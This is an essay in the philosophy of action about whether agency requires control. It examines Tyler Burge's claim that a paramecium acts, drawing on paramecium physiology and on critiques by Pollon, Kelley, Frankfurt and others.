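# Does agency require control? Burge on primitive action and the definition of goal-directed systems

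## What the question asks: action, agency and kinds of control

In the philosophy of action, an action is something an individual does, as opposed to something that merely happens to it or in it. A wink is an action and a twitch of the eyelid is not, even though the two can look exactly alike. Philosophers in this field try to explain what this difference consists in. An agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity.

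Harry Frankfurt gave this difficulty its usual name in a 1978 paper, *The Problem of Action*. Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* quotes his statement of the problem, which is to explain the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him". Kelley's other examples include a squirrel that jumps off a tree and one that is pushed, and even imagining a sunrise and having the image pop into one's head. The way a movement looks does not settle whether it is an action. In *The Problem of Action*, a set of course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, one person trips and falls downstairs. Buster, who has noticed how much sympathy the fall attracted, then throws himself down so expertly that onlookers take it for another accident, but only his descent is an action.

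### A narrow answer and a broad one

The most widespread answer goes back to Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. On this causal theory of action, or standard theory, an action is a bodily movement that the agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, but still be going only for the haircut. Each desire, paired with its belief, gives him a reason to go. Davidson argued that Larry acts on the pair that causes the trip, and that opponents of the causal theory have no good way to distinguish the reason he acts on from the one he merely has. Some opponents reply that it is enough to ask what Larry would have done if Gus had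 stopped cutting hair. A movement counts as an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may unintentionally alert a burglar, and for Davidson alerting the burglar is also an action, because it is the same movement under another description.

Davidson knew how much depends on the words "in the right way". In his 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens. A belief and a desire have caused the movement they would justify, but the climber did not let go intentionally, and most philosophers would add that he did not act at all. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Some try to exclude them by requiring that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's movement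 fails this requirement because his hands would have opened the same way if the rope had been stickier. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci argues more drastically that the climber's case troubles us because control is missing, and that a theory of action should start from control instead of from mental causes.

At the other extreme, Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, hold that to act is simply to cause an event. Acid that dissolves a lump of zinc acts on the zinc. Richard Taylor had objected that it is never "up to" the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman answer that a thing can have a power without being able to choose whether to exercise it. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, adds that "grind" has the same meaning whether a cook grinds meat or a bird's gizzard grinds seeds, so the idea of thought or intention cannot be part of what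 the verb means. The view still separates winks from twitches. A person whose eyelids flutter because of a tic has not made them flutter. Something in the person's nervous system presumably has, and it would then be an agent too.

Each of these answers nearly settles in advance whether agency requires control. If acid acts, agency does not require control in any interesting sense. If only beings with beliefs and desires act, a single-celled organism does not act, however well it steers. The cases worth arguing over lie in between. Ants building a nest, for example, seem to act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not. Defenders of the standard theory can allow for such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, one can read their theory as an account of one central kind of agency, which leaves room for more basic kinds.

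The field increasingly divides the subject along these lines. Pacherie's short survey *Agency* (2026) covers intentional agency, simpler or minimal agency, conscious agency and joint agency (several agents acting together). Pacherie objects to the older approach because anyone who starts from human intentional action finds it hard to say anything positive about the elementary forms. The question about control belongs mainly to minimal agency, which concerns the conditions a simple piece of behaviour must meet to be agency at all. These conditions are also discussed outside philosophy departments. The opening session of IVADO's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), a May symposium in Montréal on philosophy and artificial intelligence, was about the minimal conditions, necessary or sufficient, for agency.

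### Five senses of "control"

Kelley observes that theories of control often mistake one kind of control for control as such. At least five senses matter here.

- Influence is the weakest. A system has influence when what it does makes a difference to the outcome. A driver who waves at a friend and knocks the steering wheel with an arm influences the wheel. Kelley, whose example this is, would not call it control, because the driver was not aiming to move the wheel.
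- Feedback control corrects a process by the measured difference between its present state and a set state. A car's cruise control compares the actual speed with the speed the driver chose, and raises or lowers engine power to close the gap.
- Feedforward control sets a movement's course in advance, with no correction while it runs. A darts player fixes the dart's speed and direction before letting go and can do nothing about a draught afterwards.
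- Standby control is the ability to intervene in a process, whether or not anyone uses it. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has it throughout a lesson in which the learner never needs help.
- Guidance is Frankfurt's term for the agent's own direction of a movement, as opposed to direction by a mechanism within the agent. A person running a finger along a line of small print guides the finger.

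While that person reads, their pupils widen and narrow with the light. This is rather good feedback control, but the reader does not guide it. In the passages that Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt counts a movement as purposive when adjustments would compensate for whatever threw it off course. Compensation is not enough for action on this account, because Frankfurt separates purposive movements that the agent guides from those guided by a mechanism that we cannot identify with the agent.

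Guidance differs from the other four senses because, to establish it, we must already know which directing counts as the agent's own. We can establish feedback control, for example, by studying how a process responds to disturbance, without asking whose process it is. Di Nucci sees a related danger of circularity. If controlling is itself something we do, and an action is whatever we control, then the definition of action relies on action. To avoid this, Di Nucci proposes that guidance is a passive kind of control, which a person can have without doing any controlling.

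An individual can also influence its own movements without guiding them. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, points out that a standing commitment to eating fruit makes a person more likely to pick up an apple. The commitment belongs to the whole person and affects what the person does, but it may be only a background condition for the reaching, which something else guides. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the experience of controlling one's actions from the objective facts about who did what. All five senses above concern those facts.

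### Who or what does the controlling

In the simplest case, the whole individual is in control, as when someone decides to kick a ball and kicks it. But a part of the individual may be in control instead. For example, a system in the body controls digestion and keeps it going despite many kinds of disturbance. Kelley imagines a person who feels their stomach gurgle and forms the aim of digesting. Digestion reliably follows, but the aim does nothing to explain why, so the person does not control it.

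The controller may also be outside the individual. In another of Kelley's cases, a patient has just formed the intention to kick a leg when a mind-reading doctor, who wants to oblige, taps the patient's knee with a hammer. The leg goes up, as the patient intended, and the doctor is skilled enough to have brought this about despite many obstacles. Kelley concludes that the doctor, not the patient, controls the kick. Had the patient known about the doctor and counted on the tap as a way of kicking, both would have controlled the kick, in different ways and to different degrees. So a movement can have more than one controller.

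The line between what an individual does and what its parts do is hard to draw even for human beings. When someone raises an arm, events in the brain and nerves cause the arm to rise. Alvarez and Hyman doubt that the person causes those events; they think that parts of the person's body do. They are unsure whether the person or parts of the body cause the muscles to contract, and suspect that the line is vague. If it is vague in an animal with a brain and separate muscles, we have little reason to expect a sharper one in a single-celled organism.

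### Needing control and control being enough

"Agency is a matter of control" can mean two things, and either could be true while the other is false. It can mean that control is necessary for agency, so that whenever an individual acts, it controls the movement. It can also mean that control is sufficient for agency, so that whenever an individual controls one of its own movements, that movement is an action.

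Many philosophers take some version of the necessity claim for granted. Ferrero, in *Action*, calls it uncontroversial that an action has a subject who exercises some privileged and direct control. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, base their account of agency in living things on control within hierarchical structures. Kelley defends both necessity and sufficiency, holding that action is movement the mover controls. Di Nucci argues for necessity from our reaction to cases like the climber's. The argument is suggestive, but Di Nucci concedes that a theory might explain the reaction without a control condition, and that sufficiency would need a separate argument. Kelley thinks the climber did have a small degree of control over the drop, because he wanted to drop the man and would have been unnerved into dropping him in a range of similar situations.

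A counterexample to necessity would be an individual that acts without controlling what it does, and a counterexample to sufficiency would be one that controls a movement of its own without acting. Whether either can be found depends on the sense of "control". Influence is not sufficient for action, because a person who eats a heavy dinner influences their digestion for hours, and digesting is not an action. It is much harder to find an action over which the agent has no influence. If control means guidance, sufficiency is harder to refute than necessity. "The agent's own direction of a movement" is already so close to "action" that a counterexample to sufficiency is hard even to describe, whereas the claim that every action needs guidance can be challenged by citing any creature that seems to act but is too simple to direct anything. The adjusting pupils are an intermediate case. They show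 that feedback control somewhere inside an individual is not enough for action, but a defender of sufficiency can fairly reply that a part of the person controls the pupils and the person does not.

Someone who thinks action requires control can also answer any proposed counterexample in two ways, by arguing that it does involve control or that it isn't an action. Kelley is inclined to deny that the simplest organisms act, but concedes that this still has to be argued for. A counterexample therefore needs a reason, independent of control, for thinking that the creature acts.

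*Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon 2019) examines Tyler Burge's writings of 2009 and 2010 in detail. Burge holds that organisms as simple as a paramecium, a single-celled swimmer, act although they have no intentions and represent no goals. On Burge's account, their movements are actions because the whole organism behaves in a functional and coordinated way, and because this behaviour comes from its central behavioural capacities and not from its subsystems alone. Burge writes of coordination where Frankfurt and Kelley write of guidance and control. Whether that is more than a difference of wording depends on what happens in the cell when it swims.

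## A paramecium swimming: Burge's case for primitive action

A paramecium is a single cell, between 0.1 and 0.3 millimetres long, that lives in ponds and lakes and eats bacteria, yeast and algae. It has no nerves or muscles. Thousands of tiny hairs called cilia beat against the water and move the cell at about a millimetre per second. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* (Brette, 2021) reviews what biologists know about this swimming. Much of that knowledge goes back to the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who watched paramecia under the microscope around 1900. The cell is nicknamed a "swimming neuron" because its electrical signals work much like those of a nerve cell.

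### How the cell swims, turns and feeds

*Paramecium tetraurelia*, a commonly studied species, has about 4,000 cilia. Each is a hundredth of a millimetre long and beats 10 to 20 times a second. The power stroke points backwards and to one side, so the cell moves forward in a spiral, rolling about its long axis roughly once a second. Water is very thick for so small a swimmer, and Brette compares the cell to a person swimming in honey. It cannot glide, so it stops as soon as its cilia stop. Each cilium beats slightly out of step with its neighbours, and waves of beating pass over the surface. If all the cilia beat at once, the cell would move in jerks.

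These waves arise because each cilium pushes water against its neighbours and because the flexible body connects them. Brette writes that this coordination happens "in the absence of any central agency". Biologists once thought that the cell might time the waves electrically, but its voltage is practically the same everywhere at any given moment, so no electrical wave can cross it and keep the cilia in step.

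When the front of a paramecium bumps into something solid, the cell backs off, turns and swims forward again. Biologists call this the avoiding reaction.

1. The contact opens channels in the cell membrane. Charged particles flow in, and the voltage across the membrane rises from its resting value of about −30 to −20 millivolts.
2. If the voltage rises far enough, a second set of channels, in the cilia themselves, opens and lets in calcium. This is the action potential, the kind of electrical pulse that nerve cells also produce.
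3. The concentration of calcium inside the cell is normally 50 to 200 nanomoles per litre. Above about 1,000, the cilia reverse their power stroke, and the cell swims backwards for a fraction of a second.
4. The cell binds the calcium or pumps it out, and the cilia go back to their normal stroke. Those at the front do so first. While front and rear are beating differently, the front end swings round, although biologists do not yet know exactly how.
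5. Once all the cilia beat normally again, the cell swims forward in its new direction.

After a light touch the cell may only swing a little to one side, while a very strong stimulus can make it retreat a long way and turn in a full circle. But when the rear is touched, the voltage falls, the cilia beat up to twice as fast, and the cell speeds away forwards.

Jennings reported that the cell always turns towards the side of its body away from the mouth, though Brette notes that nobody has measured this systematically. Even if Jennings was right, the cell's new direction relative to the obstacle is effectively random, because the cell keeps rolling and that side may be facing anywhere when it turns.

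This one reaction lets a paramecium do more than get around obstacles. For instance, paramecia gather in a drop of weak acid, although nothing steers them into it. A cell that happens to swim into the drop keeps its course, but it gives the avoiding reaction when it reaches the edge from the inside, so it stays in. Paramecia also collect in water close to the temperature they are used to. When the temperature around a cell moves away from this value in either direction, avoiding reactions become more frequent for a while, and when it moves closer, they become rarer.

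Feeding depends on the cilia too. According to Pollon, paramecia are filter feeders that eat more or less continuously, since currents from their cilia wash food into a groove leading to the mouth. A paramecium may also come to rest against a decaying plant. The cilia touching the plant then stop moving, as do most of the others, but those around the mouth beat strongly and draw in bacteria.

### Which steps involve feedback

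Brette doubts that the action potential can be said to control the cell's behaviour. Researchers on movement usually describe feedforward control as involving planning a movement that suits the goal, but in a paramecium the action potential produces one type of movement whatever the goal or the stimulus. In feedback control, the error determines the correction, as when a cruise control adds power because the car is too slow. But a paramecium that meets worse conditions turns in an arbitrary direction, and turns again if the new course is no better. Brette concludes that the cell moves by trial and error, and compares this with natural selection, in which random variation and the elimination of failures produce results that look planned.

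This conclusion concerns the direction of swimming. Other parts of the process involve feedback, and in one of them there is a good case for calling it feedback control.

The most obvious feedback runs through the surroundings, since what the cell does affects what touches it next, which affects what it does next. If a paramecium's first turn leaves it facing the same wall, it hits the wall again and reverses again. Brette rightly calls this a closed loop, but a closed loop need not contain any correction towards a set state. The feedback inside the cell during the action potential is similar. Incoming calcium shuts the channels it came through within a few milliseconds. This ends the pulse and helps determine how long the cell swims backwards, but it does not fit the retreat to the obstacle.

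A much slower process is the better candidate for feedback control. When experimenters raise the concentration of potassium in the water, a paramecium may stop responding to stimulation altogether. After a couple of hours, its behaviour is normal again. Its resting voltage, which the extra potassium had shifted, has also returned to its original value, apparently because the membrane's permeability to certain particles has changed. So the cell does return one of its own states to a set value after a disturbance. But this process regulates the cell's readiness to respond, and the direction in which it swims is still a matter of chance.

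The temperature case is harder to classify. The direction of each turn is arbitrary, but how often the cell turns depends on whether it is getting closer to its usual temperature, and that looks more like regulation. Biologists have studied this possibility more thoroughly in bacteria.

### Burge's account of primitive agency

Burge presented his account in the article *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and again in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Pollon notes that the relevant passages are usually identical word for word. The book is mainly about perception, and its longest part, according to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is some 260 pages on the science of perception and Burge's own theory. The book discusses agency because Burge thinks that perception grew out of older ways of dealing with the environment. Organisms fed and moved about in ways that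 met their needs before any of them perceived anything. If some of this was action, then a definition of action cannot presuppose perception or any other way of representing the world.

Burge starts with kinds of behaviour that he thinks we judge to be active by their nature, such as swimming, eating, navigating, mating, preying on other animals and caring for young. People, fish and paramecia all swim. Since they are all doing the same kind of thing, and it is an active kind, all three at least initially count as acting.

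He then describes what the examples have in common. Action, he says, is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism", and it must come from the individual's central behavioural capacities, "not purely from subsystems". By coordination he means that central capacities coordinate the organism's subsystems, or that they are themselves coordinated with the peripheral processes that carry them out. He uses this description to guide his thinking and help unify the examples, and does not intend it as a definition.

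Each part of the description excludes something. Growth is excluded because it is not behaviour. Burge also holds that plants do not behave, though Pollon points out that biologists use the word differently. The passage of proteins through a paramecium's membrane is excluded because it does not involve the whole organism in a unified way. Even within a single activity, Burge separates what the organism does from what its parts do. Eating is an activity of the whole paramecium, while the widening of its gullet is that of a subsystem only.

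The word "functioning" introduces the natural norms of the article's title. A norm here is a standard by which something can go well or badly. People set many norms for themselves, such as finishing a race in under an hour, but a natural norm applies whether or not anyone has set it or knows about it. A paramecium needs to eat, so its feeding is going badly if its cilia beat too weakly to bring in food, even though it has no idea how feeding should go. Kelley says that primitive agency involves meeting a standard, but not necessarily one that the agent set. Burge ties biological function to surviving long enough to mate. These norms alone cannot distinguish action from passive behaviour, because shivering also serves an animal's needs and Burge classes it as passive. The distinction therefore depends on the requirement of central behavioural capacities, and Pollon argues that no biological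 reading of that requirement succeeds.

### Why intention and representation ask too much

Burge objects that making beliefs, desires or intentions necessary for action is "hyper-intellectualizing" it. Buehler similarly argues that sharks act when they mate and ants act when they walk home, but that ants are very unlikely to form intentions with the structure of a thought. A theory that requires such intentions must either credit ants with them or deny that ants act. It also fits some human behaviour badly, since a boxer slipping a punch or someone tying their shoelaces may not be acting on such an intention.

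A more modest theory could include the ants by requiring only a state that represents the goal in some way, perhaps as an image rather than a thought. Buehler considers theories of this type more promising as accounts of animals in general. The paramecium is important to Burge because he thinks it does not meet even this requirement. It eats without perceiving the food or representing being fed.

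Pollon mentions that the philosopher Ruth Millikan finds the simplest kind of representation in single-celled organisms. If she is right, a paramecium is a poor example of action without representation, though it could still be an example of action without intention.

Fulda, a philosopher who uses bacteria as the test case, also wants to avoid having to choose between mere machines and full-blown thinkers. Fulda argues that single cells are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. Fulda sees agency as an organism's capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities its surroundings offer, and this capacity does not presuppose cognition. Fulda's account differs from Burge's, but both philosophers tie agency to how an organism as a whole deals with its environment, and neither looks for a mental state behind the movement.

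These arguments count against requiring intention or representation for action, but not yet against requiring control. Frankfurt also did not think that only sophisticated creatures act, and Buehler credits him with demanding that an account of agency cover every kind of agent, in every species. So someone can accept all of Burge's claims about intellectualism and still think that action is movement under the agent's guidance.

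### What Burge writes about control

Burge's description of action does not list control or guidance among its conditions, but he says the description is not a definition, so leaving them out does not amount to denying that action requires them. Summarizing his position as "action without control" would therefore overstate it. In the passages that Pollon quotes, Burge rejects a requirement of representational states but not a requirement of control.

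Burge even relies on control in one place, to explain the difference between central and peripheral processes. He observes that in larger animals it corresponds roughly to the difference between processes that the central nervous system controls and those it does not. He then suggests that one can make a start on "analogous points" for a paramecium. So in animals with a nervous system, the behaviour he counts as action is, roughly, behaviour under central control. This is control by a part of the animal, and "control" here could mean as little as influence. Still, if he thought control had nothing to do with action, this would be a strange way to explain action.

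Two other remarks come closer to a denial. Burge allows that agency at the most basic levels may be "just reaction". Many philosophers exclude reflexes from action because they are inflexible. Burge, as Pollon points out, excludes them because they are not available to central coordination. In his view, an inflexible response can be an action if it is the right kind of response by the whole organism.

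The other remark comes near the end of the 2009 article and concerns agents that do represent their goals. Kelley quotes Burge as writing that such an agent "does not act blindly", since it perceives and sets its goals itself. This suggests that a primitive agent does act blindly, and so lacks what Kelley calls reflexive control, an individual's control over its own movement, which requires an aim of its own. The remark is compatible with a primitive agent having control in a weaker sense, since a thermostat has no aims either but is a standard example of feedback control.

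Even if the paramecium's behaviour is "just reaction", its responses can change with experience. In an experiment that Brette accepts as a documented case of learning, Hennessey and colleagues played paramecia a tone and gave them an electric shock partway through it. At first the cells reacted only to the shock, but after a few trials they gave the avoiding reaction when the tone began. This response was specific to the tone used in training, 300 or 500 hertz, and stopped after the tone was repeatedly played without a shock. In another experiment, a cell reached the dead end of a channel too narrow to turn in. It backed off and returned some forty times in about a minute, and then its retreats suddenly became several millimetres long. A paramecium's behaviour therefore depends partly on what has happened to that individual. This is some support for attributing the behaviour to the individual,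 but it does not show that the individual has an aim.

Burge's description differs most clearly from Frankfurt's guidance on compensation. Kelley takes guidance to require a mechanism that compensates for disturbances, while Burge requires coordination, which need not include such a mechanism. For example, a strong heat stimulus at the rear of a paramecium makes its cilia strike backwards together, like the arms in butterfly stroke, and the cell lurches forward and then almost stops. The stroke is coordinated whether or not anything would have corrected it. Some movements could therefore count as actions on Burge's description but not on Kelley's reading of Frankfurt, though it does not follow that primitive agents lack guidance.

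Burge claims that an individual can act without intending anything and without perceiving or representing a goal, so long as its behaviour is functional, belongs to the whole organism and comes from its central behavioural capacities.

### The argument in steps

Burge's reasoning about the paramecium can be set out like this:

1. Swimming and eating are active kinds of behaviour: whatever swims or eats is doing something.
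2. A paramecium swims and eats.
3. Its swimming and eating are behaviour of the whole cell and serve the cell's biological needs.
4. They issue from the cell's central behavioural capacities, which coordinate its parts.
5. So a paramecium acts when it swims or eats.
6. A paramecium has no intentions, and it neither perceives nor represents goals.
7. So action requires no intention, and no perception or representation of a goal.

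To reach a conclusion about steering, one has to add a premise from physiology. It is Brette's and not Burge's:

8. A paramecium neither plans the direction of its turns nor corrects that direction towards a set state.
9. So action requires neither feedforward nor feedback control of direction.

Premises 1 to 4 do not rule out any form of control. Premise 3 presupposes influence, because swimming can serve the cell's needs only if it affects where the cell ends up. Premise 6 rules out reflexive control, since a creature that represents no goals has no aim in Kelley's sense. Premise 8 rules out feedforward and feedback control, but only over direction. None of these premises rules out standby control, because the avoiding reaction remains ready to interrupt the cell while it swims forward undisturbed, although one may ask whether this readiness belongs to the cell or only to its channels.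 They do not rule out guidance either, unless guidance requires an aim or a correcting mechanism.

Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, holds that an agent must be able to exercise some degree of control. This requirement is weak enough to be compatible with Burge's view if the paramecium's influence over its own movement counts as a low degree of control. The two views conflict only if control must involve an aim or a correction.

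The first premise is the most open to attack. We say that a paramecium swims, but we also say that a gizzard grinds seeds, and Hyman concludes from the shared verb only that grinding needs no thought. If the verb were enough to establish action, acid would act too, because it dissolves things. Burge wants a narrower notion of action, so he needs a reason to treat a cell's swimming as the same kind of activity as a fish's. Pollon objects that this is the point in dispute between Burge and the theories he criticises, and that Burge offers no evidence about how people judge such cases.

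Burge could reply with his general view of concepts, that people often recognise instances of a concept before they can state what the instances have in common. Biologists could tell fish from other animals long before they had a good theory of what fish are. Burge says he doubts that there is an independent criterion for action by a whole individual, and that an amoeba's eating seems to carry as much weight as the coordination of its behaviour. Starting an inquiry from examples is reasonable, but on the same view some of the first examples may turn out to be mistakes, as when people counted whales as fish. A disputed starting example is therefore weak evidence against someone who thinks that all action requires an aim, because that person will say that counting the paramecium's swimming as action is the same kind of mistake.

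Pollon gives another reason for including simple organisms, which does not depend on the verb. The alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia* respond to several features of their surroundings at once, and move towards the best overall place for them given their often competing needs. Pollon argues that moving around the environment in this way is the basic form of agency, and that human bodily actions are instances of it. A paramecium, which responds to chemicals, temperature, light and touch, would probably qualify. This is a better reason than a shared verb, but it still depends on control, because Pollon says the organisms use their senses to *guide* their movement, and the best place can easily be read as a state towards which the movement tends.

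The physiology also raises a problem for one of Burge's examples. To show that eating involves the whole paramecium, he says that the body rotates until the side with the gullet opening faces the food. Brette reports that the cell turns away from its mouth side and does not reach an attractive substance by turning towards it, so the rotation Burge describes cannot be the turn in the avoiding reaction. Perhaps some other movement brings the mouth round when the cell settles on a surface. In any case, Burge could point out that when a resting paramecium feeds, most of its cilia become inactive while those around the mouth beat vigorously, which is a pattern across the whole cell.

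### Whether coordination is a kind of control

The argument now depends on premise 4. If the coordination that Burge requires is itself control, then his paramecium shows only how little control action needs, and is not a counterexample to the claim that action needs control.

One experiment shows that the action potential coordinates the cilia during the avoiding reaction, so that the whole organism moves instead of twitching locally. When something touches the front of a normal paramecium hard enough, cilia reverse all over the cell. Takahashi and Naitoh, whose work Brette describes, touched mutants whose cilia had defective calcium channels, and only the cilia at the point of contact reversed. The membrane voltage also combines the effects of different stimuli. Touches at different places add up in it, and heat, cold and many chemicals affect behaviour by changing it. *An electrophysiological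 and kinematic model of Paramecium, the "swimming neuron"*, a later study, models the action potential using recordings of live, immobilised paramecia and simultaneous measurements of how their cilia beat.

The voltage is thus the best candidate for a central behavioural capacity in a paramecium, or at least for what underlies one. It is a better candidate than the nucleus, which might seem the obvious analogue of a brain and regulates almost everything in the cell by switching genes on and off, but which, as Pollon notes, does not organise swimming from moment to moment. If this is correct, "central" does not refer to a place. Jennings and a colleague cut paramecia in two below the groove that leads to the mouth, and both pieces could still turn in much the same way. We would expect this if a voltage across the membrane coordinates the turn, because each piece has its own membrane.

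Forward swimming supports Burge's case less well, although swimming is his leading example. The waves of beating that make it efficient come from the water and the flexible body, not from a central source. Burge says that coordination must come from central capacities, so these waves are not the kind he requires. The best reply is that the waves settle only the timing of the strokes. The voltage affects how fast the cilia beat and whether they drive the cell forwards or backwards, so a state of the whole cell still helps to determine that it swims forward at a certain speed.

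This reply seems right, but it implies that "action without control" still involves control in the weakest sense, which is influence. The reply defends the example on the grounds that a state of the whole cell influences what thousands of its parts do. Coordination as Burge understands it always involves at least this much control, because central capacities that made no difference to the subsystems would not be coordinating them.

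Other philosophers disagree about whether it amounts to more. Buehler conjectures that an individual's guidance of a process consists partly in its central structures controlling that process. These structures integrate and coordinate the activity of subsystems, and they need not be psychological. If a cell-wide voltage counts as a central structure, Burge's primitive actions may well be guided, and his view is closer to Frankfurt's than their different terms make it seem. Babcock and McShea hold that a goal-directed thing is an agent only if it has the right kind of internal hierarchy, which gives it some degree of control. Kelley would answer that none of this amounts to the paramecium controlling its own movement, because the paramecium has no aim for the movement to satisfy.

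Buehler's conjecture fits the physiology better than a blanket denial of control, because it allows for the difference between the normal cell and the mutant. The normal cell's response belongs to the whole organism in a way that the mutant's local reversal does not, and neither cell has an aim that could explain the difference. But influence from a central state is too common to identify action. When calcium rises inside a paramecium, the cell also contracts. The contraction involves the whole cell and can come from the same signal that reverses the cilia, yet it is far from obvious that the paramecium is doing anything when it contracts.

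## A freezing deer and a monkey whose attention is caught: the animal and its parts

A deer that steps onto a road at night may freeze in the headlights of a car. Freezing involves its whole body, and many muscles must work together to hold the rigid posture. Yet freezing looks more like something that happens to the deer than something the deer does. Shivering is similar. It starts when the body gets too cold and stops when it has warmed up. This is feedback control, much like a car's cruise control. But we would not normally say that a shivering person is busy keeping warm, though we would say it of someone stamping their feet.

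Frankfurt's own example is the pupil of the eye, which widens as the light fades. In a passage quoted in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (Aguilar 2020), he uses it to distinguish the task of explaining what guided behaviour is from the task of saying when the guidance comes from the agent and not from "some local process going on within the agent's body". He contrasts the pupil with a spider walking across a table. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the example, the spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have a purpose for the spider.

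The process behind a pupil's movement can be very local. According to *Brain control?* (2011), a news report on research at Johns Hopkins University, the pupil can narrow without any input from the brain in most mammals. That finding doesn't cover widening, but it shows that an adjustment can work well without involving the animal's brain, let alone the whole animal. But people's pupils also widen when they are excited or thinking hard, so a state of the whole person can influence the pupil even though the person does not guide it.

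All these cases involve control in the sense of influence, and several also involve feedback control. But it is unclear whether the control is the animal's own, as Frankfurt requires of guidance.

### Burge's three groups

Burge sorts what goes on in an animal into actions, passive behaviours and processes that belong only to a subsystem. He sorts them by asking whether we can attribute a process to the whole animal and, if so, whether it comes from the animal's central behavioural capacities.

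Pollon illustrates the first of these tests with someone who turns their head towards a noise. The person turns the head, even though the balance system, the muscles and the visual system all contribute. During the turn the eyes also make saccades, quick jumps from one point to another. Burge attributes these to the system that moves the eyes, so for him they are not behaviour. He says the same of muscle spasms, the firing of neurons and the simplest reflexes. In a reflex arc, a signal travels by a short path from a sense organ to a muscle, as when a tap below the knee makes the leg kick. Burge writes that in fairly complex animals this path does not go through the central nervous system, and that such reflexes are not available for central coordination.

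Freezing, shivering, coughing and sneezing pass this test, because it is the whole animal that freezes or sneezes. They usually serve its needs too. Coughing, for instance, clears the airways. Burge nevertheless counts them as passive, because they are "reflexive, peripheral processes" that do not normally come from coordination with central capacities. In the case of freezing, he also thinks that its function is to shut down the deer's central behavioural capacities, which would make it an interruption of the deer's agency.

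The word "normally" matters because a person who coughs to attract attention is acting. The same movement of the chest and throat can therefore belong to either group. As with winks and twitches, the difference must lie in where the movement comes from.

Arnellos and Moreno (2015), in *Multicellular agency*, exclude freezing, coughing and sneezing for another reason. They define agency as an organism's functional modification of its environment, and they think these behaviours do not change the environment in a way that benefits the organism. With this definition, they don't need to say what is central and what is peripheral. But it also seems to exclude a cat waiting motionless beside a mousehole. The cat is doing something, although for the moment it changes nothing around it. Looking only at a behaviour's effects is therefore a poor way to separate the waiting cat from the frozen deer.

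### Pollon's objection

Pollon argues that Burge cannot separate them either. Everything depends on what central behavioural capacities are, and Burge's main clue is his comparison with the central nervous system of larger animals. Pollon tries out one reading of this clue after another:

1. In a single cell, the obvious counterpart of a central nervous system is the nucleus, which regulates nearly every process. If whatever the nucleus controls is action, all the cell's behaviour is action, and perhaps its digestion as well.
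2. Suppose that the control must be direct. The nucleus directly controls cell division, which Pollon treats as the single-celled version of mating, but it does not directly control swimming or eating. The cell membrane and the cytoskeleton, an internal scaffolding that gives the cell its shape, are better candidates for those. But they do not directly control division, and they also help to control digestion and the passage of proteins. No single part controls all the actions and nothing else.
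3. Animals with brains present the same difficulty. One area of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, starts shivering, and neurons in another area stop it. The brain stem controls coughing and sneezing. The deer's freezing probably needs both perception of the headlights and commands from the brain to the muscles. All of Burge's passive behaviours therefore come under the control of the central nervous system.
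4. One might then narrow down what counts as central. Leaving out the spinal cord removes the simplest reflexes, and leaving out the hypothalamus and brain stem removes shivering and coughing. That leaves the two hemispheres of the cerebrum, which do most of the brain's perceiving and planning. The line between action and passive behaviour now falls where Burge wants it in large animals, but only because it picks out behaviour that depends on representations. A paramecium has no hemispheres, so it no longer acts.
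5. The remaining option is to rely on the examples and leave open what they have in common. But then no discovery about organisms could count against the account, and it becomes trivial.

The third step raises a more serious problem than the first because the hypothalamus turns shivering on and off, whereas someone might say that the nucleus merely influences swimming, in the way that a good breakfast influences a run. If "central" means "in the central nervous system", shivering is about as centrally controlled as anything an animal does.

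Burge need not mean that, though. He says only that the anatomical distinction fits roughly, and his term refers to capacities, not organs. His remarks on reflexes suggest another reading, on which a behaviour is central if the animal can coordinate it with the other things it is doing. A deer can put off drinking while it listens for a wolf. If it cannot put off shivering too, the two behaviours differ in a way that does not depend on where in the brain each begins. This reading would give a blurred line, since people can hold back a cough for a while during a concert, but Burge expects borderline cases.

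The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Even if all of a mammal's central capacities rely on representations, this shows only that mammals act by means of representations, which Burge can accept. It does not show that representation is what makes their behaviour action. Similarly, mammals use bones and muscles to swim, but this does not show that swimming requires bones.

Control from the hemispheres does not guarantee that a person is acting, either. Aguilar mentions anarchic hand syndrome, in which one of a patient's hands appears to carry out complex actions that the patient does not regard as their own. These movements presumably require much perception and motor planning, but it is doubtful that the patient performs them. Philosophers who explain action by intentions face a similar difficulty, which Aguilar describes as the problem of the absent agent. If states inside a person fully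 produce and steer a movement, it is unclear what the person contributes. So Burge is not the only one who has trouble saying when control within an animal is control by the animal, and adding representations to a theory does not solve the problem.

The remaining part of the objection concerns single cells. Even if a paramecium's membrane voltage plays the role of central capacities, this does not distinguish the cell's actions from its passive behaviour.

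### How much it helps to offer no definition

Burge's best reply is that he never offered a definition. He says that anatomy and physiology can sometimes show which capacities are central, "but not always". If people can recognise instances of a concept before they can define it, they can work towards better criteria by arguing and by giving more weight to those who know the subject. Whether those criteria are right depends on how things are. Burge might therefore have identified a real kind of agency without yet being able to say what unites its instances.

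Pollon grants much of this, but argues that the reply makes Burge's account compatible with theories Burge would reject. Someone who thinks that action requires beliefs and desires can agree that eating and swimming are actions, but only in creatures that have them. On this view, people who say that a paramecium acts are treating a simple thing as if it had a mind, as people often do.

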